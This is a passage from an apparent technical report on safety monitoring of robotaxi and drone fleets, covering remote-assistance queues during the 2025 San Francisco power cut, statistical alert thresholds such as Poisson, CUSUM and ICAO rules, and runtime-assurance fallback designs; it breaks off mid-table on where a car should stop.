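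For air taxis, landing pads are likely to run out before airspace does. Suppose a site has two pads and each landing occupies one for 3 minutes, so the site can accept 40 aircraft an hour. If one pad closes with 8 aircraft about to arrive, the last has to wait 21 minutes. If each aircraft can hold for only 10 minutes before using its battery reserve, 4 can land and the other 4 have to divert. The useful indicator is the number of inbound aircraft whose predicted wait exceeds the time they can hold. A count of aircraft in the area is less useful because it doesn't account for how much charge each has left.

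A planning service can also become overloaded. As the airspace fills, it will refuse more plans or offer later departure times, so the share of requests it refuses is another early sign. Operators should also track the service's response time, because a drone with a draining battery may need a new plan within seconds, just when bad weather has caused a hundred others to request one.

### The remote-assistance queue

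The closest counterpart on the road is the queue of vehicles waiting for a remote assistant. Suppose a fleet makes 400 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 12,000 seconds of work in an hour of 3,600 seconds, enough to keep 3.3 assistants fully busy. Four assistants could do the work on average, but requests do not arrive evenly. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how many will have to wait:

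| Assistants on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait for those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 45 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 18 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 11 seconds |
| 7 | 48% | 6% | 8 seconds |

With 7 assistants, each is idle more than half the time, but cutting the team to 4 would make two-thirds of requests wait.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, as when one car needs help with a fallen branch and another, across town, with a delivery van. A power cut breaks that assumption because hundreds of cars need help for the same reason at the same time. If requests rise fourfold to 1,600 an hour, the 7 assistants can answer only 840, so the backlog grows by 760 an hour. After 15 minutes, 190 cars are waiting and a new request will take almost 14 minutes to reach an assistant. The backlog grows more slowly once so many cars are stuck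 that few are left to send new requests, but by then the streets are blocked.

Twenty assistants would be needed to bring the share of requests that wait back to 6%. The extra assistants would have to be available almost immediately, because the queue forms faster than people can be called in. If requests return to normal after an hour, the 7 assistants have spare capacity for only 440 requests an hour and need another 1 hour and 44 minutes to clear the backlog.

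Companies usually describe their staffing as a ratio of assistants to vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or 1 for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer at most 8,400 an hour. The capacity needed depends on how often cars request help, how long the answers take and how many cars make requests at the same time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies the office questioned refused to say how often their cars need help. Without that number, the staffing ratio is a poor measure of the risk of overload.

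The senator's report focuses more on connection delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. For a car waiting to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, that difference of a tenth of a second hardly matters compared with minutes in a queue for a remote operator.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

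In a timeline for state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

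The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic, and one car could account for several. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage well. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled vehicles as a possible trade secret.

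City records give a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews at two scenes. Seven incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city believes its staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number is probably higher.

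The reports show that a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders, was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A car blocking a fire engine should be dealt with before one waiting at a quiet junction, but the dispatchers who knew which cars were urgent could not get through. Waymo later told city supervisors that it had introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency.

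Hotline waiting times during emergencies could have warned Waymo six months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, during a much smaller emergency in the city, dispatchers called the same hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor texted the company.

Judging by Waymo's figures, the difficulty seems to have come less from the total number of requests than from requests that arrived very close together, took much longer than usual or reached only some of the assistants. If its cars had asked about every one of the 7,000 dark signals, at 30 seconds each, the answers would have taken 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could do in 50 minutes. Waymo may have had fewer assistants on duty in December, and it has not published the number of requests or how long they took.

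Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, but the cars were designed to ask for confirmation, under a rule Waymo had kept from its early deployments, when its fleet was much smaller. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help, but an operator that relies on staffing alone would have to pay for enough people to handle a surge that may come once a year.

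Waymo responded by adding an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the fourfold example, the backlog is about 63 requests if the operator acts after 5 minutes, but almost 700 if it acts after 55 minutes. Fewer confirmations could mean more mistakes at dark junctions, so the operator should track unsafe crossings as well as queue length.

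### Other mass stoppages in 2026

At around 9 pm on 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in 5 minutes, but nobody came. Fortune (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

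Smy (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at about 1,000 cars, so roughly a tenth of it stopped. The cause appears to differ from San Francisco's, where a surge of requests built up over time. A fault in a shared system can stop every affected car at once, and because the queue for help forms only afterwards, monitoring it would give no warning. The queue could still show within a minute or two that the cars had stopped for a common reason, and the operator would then know to send help to the ring road first. The stoppage led China to suspend new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

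In another San Francisco stoppage, in July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock and then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Cars caught in the same jam lose charge together, and each stranded car makes the jam worse for the rest. An operator could have monitored this risk by counting the cars without enough charge to last through the predicted delay and then reach a charger.

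### Four indicators for a remote-operations centre

An operations centre should track utilisation, waiting time, the share of the fleet that is stopped, and the correlation between requests. The table follows the earlier example with 7 assistants, an assumed fleet of 2,000 cars, and a surge of only questions about dark signals.

| Indicator | Normal hour | 15 minutes into the surge |
|---|---|---|
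| Utilisation | 48% | 100% |
| Expected wait for a new request | Under 1 second | 14 minutes |
| Fleet stopped for assistance | 0.2% | 10% |
| Requests about dark signals | Almost none | 75% |

Utilisation is most useful for planning shifts. Once it reaches 100%, it is the same whether 10 cars are waiting or 500. Waiting time keeps growing, but an average based only on answered requests leaves out the cars still waiting, so it can look normal for the first few minutes of a crisis. The age of the oldest unanswered request avoids this problem.

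The share of the fleet that is stopped shows how the queue of requests affects traffic. The operator should count the cars stopped at the same moment and record where they are, because 20 cars at one junction do more harm than 20 spread across a city. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. A remote assistant who handles requests one at a time may not know which car has to move first.

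Correlation between requests can reveal the problem before the queue becomes long. One measure is the share of recent requests that have the same cause or come from the same neighbourhood. Another compares the variance of requests per minute with the average. If requests are independent, the two are about equal, so a fleet that averages 6.7 requests a minute should have a variance near 6.7. A variance of 40 in comparable hours would mean that requests tend to come in bursts and that the waiting times in the Erlang table are far too short.

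An operator can also estimate the burst of requests that a given event would cause. If 800 cars are in an area that loses power, each meets a dark signal every 4 minutes, and one in five asks for confirmation, they would produce 2,400 requests an hour, almost three times what 7 assistants can answer. Doubling the number of cars would double the requests, so the operator should repeat the calculation whenever it expands its fleet.

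## Setting alert thresholds and telling a rise from chance

The number of near misses, violations or requests for help changes from week to week even when a fleet performs as well as before. To set an alert threshold, an operator has to work out how large a rise could occur by chance and how quickly it needs to detect a real one.

### What a single week can show

Consider a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and whose cars fail to yield on left turns 5 times per million miles. The operator should expect 10 failures a week. (The number of left turns would be a better measure of exposure, but miles keep the arithmetic simple.) If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *x* failures when the expected number is μ:

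P(*x*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*x* ÷ *x*!

In a Poisson test, the operator picks a failure count that would rarely occur by chance and treats any count at or above it as an alert. With no change in its driving, the fleet has a 2.7% chance of 17 or more failures in a week, so it will reach that count about one week in 37. The chance of 20 or more is 0.35%, or about one week in 290.

The same formula gives the chance of detecting a real rise. The count would reach a threshold of 20 in only 53% of weeks if a new release doubled the rate, and in 12% of weeks if the rate rose by half.

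An operator that tracks 20 indicators makes 1,040 of these tests a year and, at 2.7% each, will get about 28 false alarms. If the indicators are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in 42% of weeks. If they are linked, as when late detections lead to hard braking, the yearly total is still about 28, but the false alarms come in bunches and look more convincing. If four real rises a year set off alarms too, only about 1 alarm in 8 would be real.

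Checking one indicator repeatedly has a similar effect. Even a threshold with a 0.35% chance of a false alarm each week has a 16% chance of at least one in a year. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports false alarm rates for an alarm meant to predict when a human driver would take over. The alarm gave a false alarm in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of those intervals.

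Betschinske and colleagues describe a related mistake called optional stopping, in which a team extends a test because the result is not yet significant. In monitoring, an analyst makes the equivalent mistake by charting the last week, then the last ten days, then the last month, until a chart shows a rise.

The operator could raise every threshold to 22, which would cut false alarms from 28 a year to fewer than one. But it would then take almost 3 weeks on average to detect a doubled rate, and 19 weeks to detect a 50% rise.

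### Adding up small rises

Suppose the fleet has 17, 16 and 19 failures in three successive weeks. None of these counts reaches 20, but the total of 52 is far above the expected 30, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 6,000 three-week periods. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects this pattern by carrying each week's excess forward:

*C* = the larger of 0 and (last week's *C* + this week's count − *k*)

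The reference value *k* depends on the rise that the operator wants to detect. For a doubling from 10 to 20 a week:

*k* = (20 − 10) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 10) = 14.43

Counts above 14.43 are more likely under the doubled rate than under the normal one, and lower counts are less likely. The three weeks bring *C* to 2.6, 4.1 and 8.7. In a normal week the count is usually below *k*, so *C* falls back to zero and the chart does not accumulate months of harmless variation.

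The chart raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a decision limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real rise. The table compares CUSUM limits with weekly thresholds for the same fleet, assuming *C* is zero when the rise begins.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling | Average time to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more in a week | 37 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 3 weeks |
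| 20 or more in a week | 290 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 22 or more in a week | 1,400 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 19 weeks |
| CUSUM above 5 | 210 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| CUSUM above 8 | 1,500 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 8 weeks |

A CUSUM limit of 8 and a weekly threshold of 22 give about the same number of false alarms, but the CUSUM detects a 50% rise 11 weeks sooner. Its advantage is smaller for a doubling, because a rise that large soon exceeds the weekly threshold. With 20 indicators, a CUSUM limit of 5 would give about five false alarms a year, and a limit of 8 would give fewer than one.

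*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) explains that this choice of *k* makes the chart a scaled version of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible rates as each new count arrives. Betschinske and colleagues discuss the same test as an alternative to tests whose results an analyst may check only once.

Operators can calculate the limit with free software such as Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit*, which finds the smallest limit for a chosen average time between false alarms. Simulation is more flexible because it can include an operator's own seasonal mileage, which a standard formula leaves out. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends simulating many periods with no real change and recording the highest value of *C* in each. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a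 year, the operator picks the limit that only 5% of the simulated years exceed.

### ICAO's alert levels

Airlines have often used a simpler rule, which ICAO set out in the 2013 edition of its safety management manual. An airline calculates the average and standard deviation of the previous year's monthly rates. It raises an alert if the rate is more than three standard deviations above the average for one month, more than two above it for two months in a row, or more than one above it for three months in a row.

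The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) entirely replaced that edition and mentions lines at one and two standard deviations only as an example. It adds that Annex 19 does not require a trigger level for every indicator. ICAO's website still presented the fourth edition just after an amendment to Annex 19 became applicable on 26 November 2026, but ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual* has taken over and expanded the guidance on analysing safety data, so it is the better source for current advice. The three-part rule is best treated as a useful convention, not an ICAO requirement.

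The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average. For the example fleet it is 3.16, so the three lines are at 13.2, 16.3 and 19.5. The rule gives an alert after one week with 20 or more failures, two in a row with 17 or more, or three in a row with 14 or more. Weeks with 17, 16 and 19 failures trigger an alert in the third week, just as they would using a CUSUM limit of 5. On average, the rule gives a false alarm every 170 weeks, and it detects a doubling in 1.7 weeks and a 50% rise in 4.7. It is nearly as good as the CUSUM and easier to explain to a manager.

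The rule is much less reliable when the operator estimates the standard deviation from a few past figures. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* works through an example with four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, which puts the highest line at 4.5. If these were accidents per million departures in a country with 2 million departures a year, the yearly counts would be 7, 5, 7 and 5, and the highest line would be at 9. A count that averages 6 would exceed that line by chance in about 1 year in 12. The lines are too close together because the four years happened to be unusually steady.

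More volatile data usually produce a higher alert threshold for the next period, as ICAO's 2018 manual acknowledges. Suppose a faulty release raised the example fleet's failures to 30 a week for six weeks last year. Including those weeks would raise the highest line from 19.5 to about 34, and a doubled failure rate would almost never cross it. The operator should leave periods with a known fault out of its baseline.

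ICAO also warns that triggers suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, better than systems in which people play an active part. Driving software is probably closer to an engine, since every copy behaves the same way. Remote assistance relies on people, so a threshold for assistants' mistakes may need more judgement.

### Rare events and new cities

A fleet that has just entered a city has too little local data for any of these rules. The operator would expect 1 failure to yield in the first 200,000 miles there, based on the fleet's average rate. If it sees 4, the local rate is 20 per million miles, four times the average, but 4 events are too few for a reliable estimate.

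The gamma-Poisson method combines the local count with what the operator already knows from other cities. It represents that knowledge as if it were *a* events in *b* million miles of earlier driving. After *x* events in *n* million miles in the new city, the updated estimate is:

rate = (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

The operator chooses *a* and *b* so that *a* ÷ *b* equals the average rate across its existing cities and √*a* ÷ *b* equals the standard deviation of their true rates. The less those rates differ between cities, the more weight the estimate gives to the earlier driving relative to the local data.

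| | Cities similar | Cities varied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between cities, per million miles | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Earlier driving counts as | 10 events in 2 million miles | 2.5 events in 0.5 million miles |
| Estimate after 4 events in 0.2 million miles | 6.4 per million | 9.3 per million |
| Chance that the true rate is above 10 | 3% | 37% |
| Estimate after 20 events in 1 million miles | 10 per million | 15 per million |
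| Chance that the true rate is above 10 | 48% | 96% |

With the same 4 events, one operator would carry on and the other would probably hold back its expansion. An operator in only three or four cities can't estimate the variation between cities well, so it should repeat the calculation assuming more variation and see whether its decision changes.

The bottom rows show how a confident assumption can hide a problem. If the new city had the fleet's average rate, the chance of 20 events in a million miles would be less than one in a million. Yet the "similar" operator still gives only even odds that the rate is above 10. A result so far from the operator's assumption is a reason to doubt it, so the operator should always run a plain Poisson test alongside the update.

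*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists conservative Bayesian inference among the most common ways to estimate automated vehicles' failure rates. In this method, the analyst considers every starting assumption that fits a few agreed facts and reports the least favourable result. This suits a safety case better than weekly monitoring, where always assuming the worst would cause too many alarms.

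An operator's baseline may contain no examples of a very rare event. Heidema and colleagues, who study disease outbreaks, point out that an ordinary CUSUM then estimates the normal rate as zero and raises an alarm at the first event. One simple correction is to calculate the rate as if the baseline contained half an event.

They also found that short baselines distorted false-alarm rates in less extreme cases. When they set limits from estimated rates without adjustment, the true average time between false alarms was shorter than intended in 40% to 60% of simulated cases. They cite advice to collect at least 200 baseline observations, or almost four years of weekly counts, but even 1,000 observations left a lot of uncertainty when the expected count was only 0.1. Few software releases last 200 weeks, so a baseline that long is not practical for a robotaxi fleet.

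A small error in the baseline can more than double the rate of false alarms. If the example fleet's true average is 11 a week, but the ten weeks in its baseline happened to average 10, it will reach the threshold of 20 in 0.9% of weeks instead of 0.35%. Heidema and colleagues' method raises the threshold enough to allow for this error. On past records of chikungunya among travellers, a version that included expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

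### What breaks the sums

All these calculations assume that exposure is known, events are independent and the operator counts them the same way throughout. Real fleets often violate all three assumptions.

Changes in exposure are the easiest to correct for. If holiday demand raises the fleet's driving to 3 million miles a week, the operator should expect 15 failures a week, and the count will reach 20 in 12% of weeks even if the vehicles drive as well as before. The threshold must rise to 27 to keep roughly the same false-alarm rate. For the CUSUM, *k* should be 7.2 for every million miles driven that week. The same correction works for the summer drop in school-bus encounters.

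A change in routes can make the cars seem to be driving worse, even when total mileage stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles, and its cars fail to yield 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times per million in the suburbs. If the fleet moves from an even split to three-quarters downtown, the expected count rises from 10 to 13, and the chance of 17 or more failures rises from 2.7% to 16%. The operator can account for the change by calculating the expected count for each area and adding them up.

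Some areas also change gradually. *FluBreaks*, a system for detecting flu outbreaks, compares each week with an average of seven recent weeks, leaving a one-week gap so that the start of an outbreak does not immediately raise the baseline. This baseline adjusts to the seasons, but it can also hide a slow deterioration. If failures rose by 3% a week, they would double in about six months, yet each week would be only about 16% above its baseline. An operator that uses a moving baseline should also compare each month with a fixed baseline.

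Clustering causes a larger statistical error, because cars that share a map or a software fault do not fail independently. Suppose the fleet's map wrongly shows a protected green arrow at some junctions. On average, two of these errors come to light each week, and five cars fail to yield at each junction before the operator corrects the map. The average is still 10 failures a week, but the count reaches 20 whenever there are four or more errors. That happens in 14% of weeks, while the Poisson test puts the chance at 0.35%.

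The operator can check for clustering by comparing the variance of its weekly counts with their average, as it would for remote-assistance requests. In the map example the variance is 50, five times the average. The operator could then count distinct faults for its statistical tests, with a threshold based on 2 faults a week. It should still keep the repeated events, because five cars failing in the same way at the same junction is strong evidence of a shared fault, and an analyst would find the cause quickly.

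A software release can change the detector as well as the driving. If the old release recognised 80% of its own failures to yield and the new one recognises all of them, the recorded count will rise by 25% even if the driving stays the same. If the new detector is worse, a real increase may not show up in the count. To separate the two effects, the operator can run one fixed version of the detection software on recordings from before and after the release. When it upgrades the detector, it can run both versions on the same month of recordings and use the ratio of the two counts to adjust the baseline.

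Regression to the mean makes interventions look more effective than they are. Suppose the operator watches 50 districts that each average 10 failures a week. In any given week, there is a 75% chance that at least one district will have 17 or more. If a district has 17 and the operator retrains the remote assistants who cover it, the count will probably fall to about 10 the next week, a 41% reduction, even if the training did nothing. A fairer test leaves out the week that prompted the intervention and compares the district with similar ones where nothing changed, though lifting a restriction needs stronger evidence than that.

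### When one event is enough

For some hazards, an operator does not need to establish that the rate has changed before acting. When a Waymo car detected possibly impassable water and drove into it in April 2026, the company restricted its fleet the same day. A single event in millions of miles is compatible with a very low rate, but it showed that the software could drive a car into water it had detected. Every car ran similar software, so the next storm could have put dozens of them in the same situation on the same afternoon.

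An operator can reasonably act on a single event if the possible harm is severe and engineers understand how it happened well enough to expect it again. If they can reproduce the failure in simulation, waiting for a second case on the road adds little information and puts people at risk. If the cause is unclear, the operator might restrict only the place or situation involved while engineers investigate.

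The list of such events should be written before any of them happens, because the people who decide may otherwise be tempted to call the first one a fluke. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the approach behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which uses preset criteria. A dedicated team analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre across the customer fleet, around the clock. If unexpected clusters appear in a region or on a stretch of road, the criteria require an immediate shutdown of the system there, and the team does not need to show that the fleet's overall rate has risen.

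If the list includes every event that looks frightening, the fleet will stop constantly, and managers will start looking for exceptions. The list should probably be short enough for a duty manager to remember.

### Setting thresholds by cost

A false-alarm rate of 0.35% is a convention, and no single rate suits every response. Asking an analyst to watch ten recordings costs so little that 28 false alarms a year may be acceptable. Suspending service in a city 28 times a year would not be. The operator can set the threshold for each response by comparing the harm of acting late with the cost of acting needlessly:

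restrict if *p* × *D* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the rise is real, *D* is the harm that a week's delay would cause if it is, and *R* is the cost of the restriction. Suppose a doubled rate means 10 extra failures to yield a week, 2% of which lead to an injury crash costing $2.5 million on average. *D* is then $500,000. If a week without unprotected left turns costs $100,000 in longer trips, the restriction is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 20%.

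To calculate *p*, the operator starts with a prior probability that the rate has doubled, then updates it using the week's count. In this example, each extra failure doubles the odds that the rate has doubled. A week with 17 failures is about 6 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one, and a week with 20 is about 48 times as likely.

| Situation | Chance of a doubled rate before seeing the count | Cost of the restriction | Count that justifies it |
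|---|---|---|---|
| Week after a release, no unprotected left turns | 5% | $100,000 | 17 |
| Ordinary week, no unprotected left turns | 0.5% | $100,000 | 21 |
| Week after a release, service suspended | 5% | $450,000 | 22 |

Operators therefore need less evidence to impose the same restriction just after a release, when a fault is more likely. Many use one threshold all year, so their alerts come either too late after a release or too often the rest of the time.

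The dollar figures are the weak point because a company has an incentive to use a high figure for *R* and a low one for *D*. The company bears most of the cost of a restriction, while the public bears much of the harm from a delay. Perren and colleagues considered whether the manufacturer or the regulator should set thresholds. A manufacturer can fit them closely to its own vehicles and ODD, but regulators then cannot easily compare companies. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could set thresholds at first, with common ones following once there is enough data. Either way, the regulator would need to see detailed evidence for each value. Requiring such evidence seems sensible for the dollar figures as well as the thresholds.

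They also expect regulators to combine data over roughly 6 to 12 months. That may be long enough to compare a fleet with human drivers, but it is far too slow to catch a faulty release, so the operator needs its own weekly thresholds.

The consequences of errors matter even more for alarms inside the vehicle. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested software that monitors a car's planned path for collisions. With one false alarm every 2 minutes, the study's own monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planning software. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. A car could not brake hard that often, though it might save a recording or slow down slightly.

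### An illustrative set of thresholds

The operator should write down the response to each threshold and name one person who can order it without calling a meeting, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The table illustrates this for an imaginary company with the robotaxi fleet described above and a separate drone service. The figures are invented, and no operator should copy them. The company normally expects one unlawful pass in 5,000 school-bus encounters and two losses of well-clear separation in 5,000 drone flight hours. At those rates, chance alone would push either indicator to its statistical threshold in less than 0.5% of periods.

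| Indicator | Exposure | Threshold | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to yield on left turns | 2 million miles a week, adjusted for area | CUSUM above 5; CUSUM above 8 | Pause the rollout of new software; ban unprotected left turns | Release safety manager |
| Pedestrians detected late | Crossings counted from reprocessed recordings | 90% chance that the rate exceeds 4 per 10,000 | Lower the speed limit for cars in the affected districts | Head of perception safety |
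| Unlawful school-bus passes | 5,000 encounters with stopped buses a week | 1 pass; 5 passes in a week | Review it the same day; avoid school-bus routes when buses are running | Road safety director |
| Entry into water that the car judged possibly impassable | Encounters with standing water | 1 entry | Close flood-prone roads to the fleet at once | Duty operations manager |
| Undetected exit from the ODD in fog | Hours driven in fog | 1 exit longer than 2 minutes | Stop dispatching cars in fog until engineers find the cause | ODD manager |
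| Drone loses well clear | 5,000 flight hours a month | 7 losses in a month | Suspend the routes involved and check detection distances | Head of flight operations |
| Age of the oldest unanswered remote-assistance request | Open requests, by neighbourhood | More than 60 seconds | Stop sending cars into the area and call in reserve assistants | Remote-operations shift supervisor |

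## Fallback and handover to a human

A duty manager can close flood-prone roads within minutes, but a car heading for an obstacle at 20 m/s may have less than a second to start braking. In that case, the car has to perform the fallback itself. A human can take over only if the vehicle alerts them early enough. Both the automatic fallback and the handover can create a new danger.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

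The software that drives a robotaxi is too complex for engineers to prove that it will never give a dangerous command. Runtime assurance is a way of designing the vehicle so that such a command does not lead to a crash. It has four parts:

- A complex controller, often containing neural networks, drives or flies the vehicle in normal operation.
- A simple backup controller can do very little, such as brake in a straight line or fly in a circle, but engineers can verify it thoroughly.
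- A monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety.
- A switching rule sets when the backup takes control and when it hands control back.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a form for drones in which the main and backup controllers both continuously receive sensor data and calculate commands, so the backup is ready as soon as the monitor switches to it. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first issued in 2017, applies the same idea to aircraft whose software is too complex to verify by the usual methods.

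Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021) point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the complex controller. This partly answers Mobileye's objection that one changed line of code undermines the evidence from earlier miles. The evidence for the backup remains valid after a software release if the release does not change the backup, the monitor or their sensors. Hobbs and colleagues still expect developers to have some confidence in the complex controller. A car that needed its backup every few minutes would be dangerous to drive behind, even if it never hit anything.

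### Switching while the backup can still recover

A vehicle can be certain to crash well before it does. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to switch at the edge of what *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always regain control. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge is at this distance:

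last safe distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while they do. The last safe point is 50 metres from the obstacle. Small errors in the monitor's assumptions have large effects:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Car switches at 50 m and everything is as assumed | Stops just short of the obstacle |
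| Car switches at 45 m | Hits it at 7.1 m/s (16 mph) |
| Car switches at 50 m, but the delay is 0.8 seconds | Hits it at 7.7 m/s (17 mph) |
| Car switches at 50 m, but the road allows only 4 m/s² | Hits it at 8.9 m/s (20 mph) |

It is better for the monitor to estimate the grip continuously and add a modest margin than to assume a wet road at all times, with braking of 2.5 m/s². Under that assumption, the car would switch away from the complex controller at 90 metres and, on dry days, brake for many obstacles that the controller was about to steer around.

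The formula works because the problem is simple, but for a drone in gusty wind among buildings, engineers may not be able to calculate the whole recovery region in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's present position many times a second. Each time, it checks that the manoeuvre stays clear of obstacles and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain, such as a circle at a safe height for a fixed-wing aircraft. The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

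*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to backups that nobody has verified in advance. Software checks each backup plan before the vehicle relies on it, so even a neural network can propose the plans. In simulated groups of F-16s, the checks prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

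The switching rule must also specify when the complex controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the vehicle is safe again, the complex controller may steer it straight back to the edge of the safe region, and the two controllers can alternate several times a second. A latched rule avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a stated condition, such as having stopped.

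None of this helps if the monitor does not detect the obstacle. A monitor that uses the same perception software as the complex controller will miss any pedestrian the controller misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a design called Perception Simplex, which aims to avoid collisions even when obstacle detection is faulty. This requires the monitor to detect obstacles independently, for example with a simple program that finds solid objects in the lidar data without identifying them.

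Backup activations are a good leading indicator. If a release raises them from 4 to 9 per 100,000 miles and all of them end safely, the crash count does not change, but the complex controller now brings the car to the edge of its recovery region more than twice as often. The operator should also record the distance to spare at each switch to the backup, and how many switches reviewers judge unnecessary.

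### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The strongest evidence for runtime assurance comes from crewed aviation. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

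In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger several seconds earlier, but he could only warn the student, who was unconscious.

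Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Neither page is dated, so the difference may come from one later rescue. According to the U.S. Air Force, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. By the rule of three, this puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 560 pull-ups, if the tests were independent and typical of real emergencies.

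These figures show that a machine can save lives by taking control from a human at the last moment. They don't include how often the system has pulled up needlessly in service or failed to prevent a crash. The system also has an easier task than a car does, because the ground is stationary and mapped, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. On a road, the obstacles move, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

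### Where a car should stop

A car that can't continue normally has three main choices.

| Response | When it suits | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on slowly to a safer place | One of several overlapping sensors has failed | A damaged system keeps driving, at a speed other drivers don't expect |
| Pull over | The side and rear sensors work and there is room | The car crosses other lanes or a cycle lane, and may move over something it has not detected |
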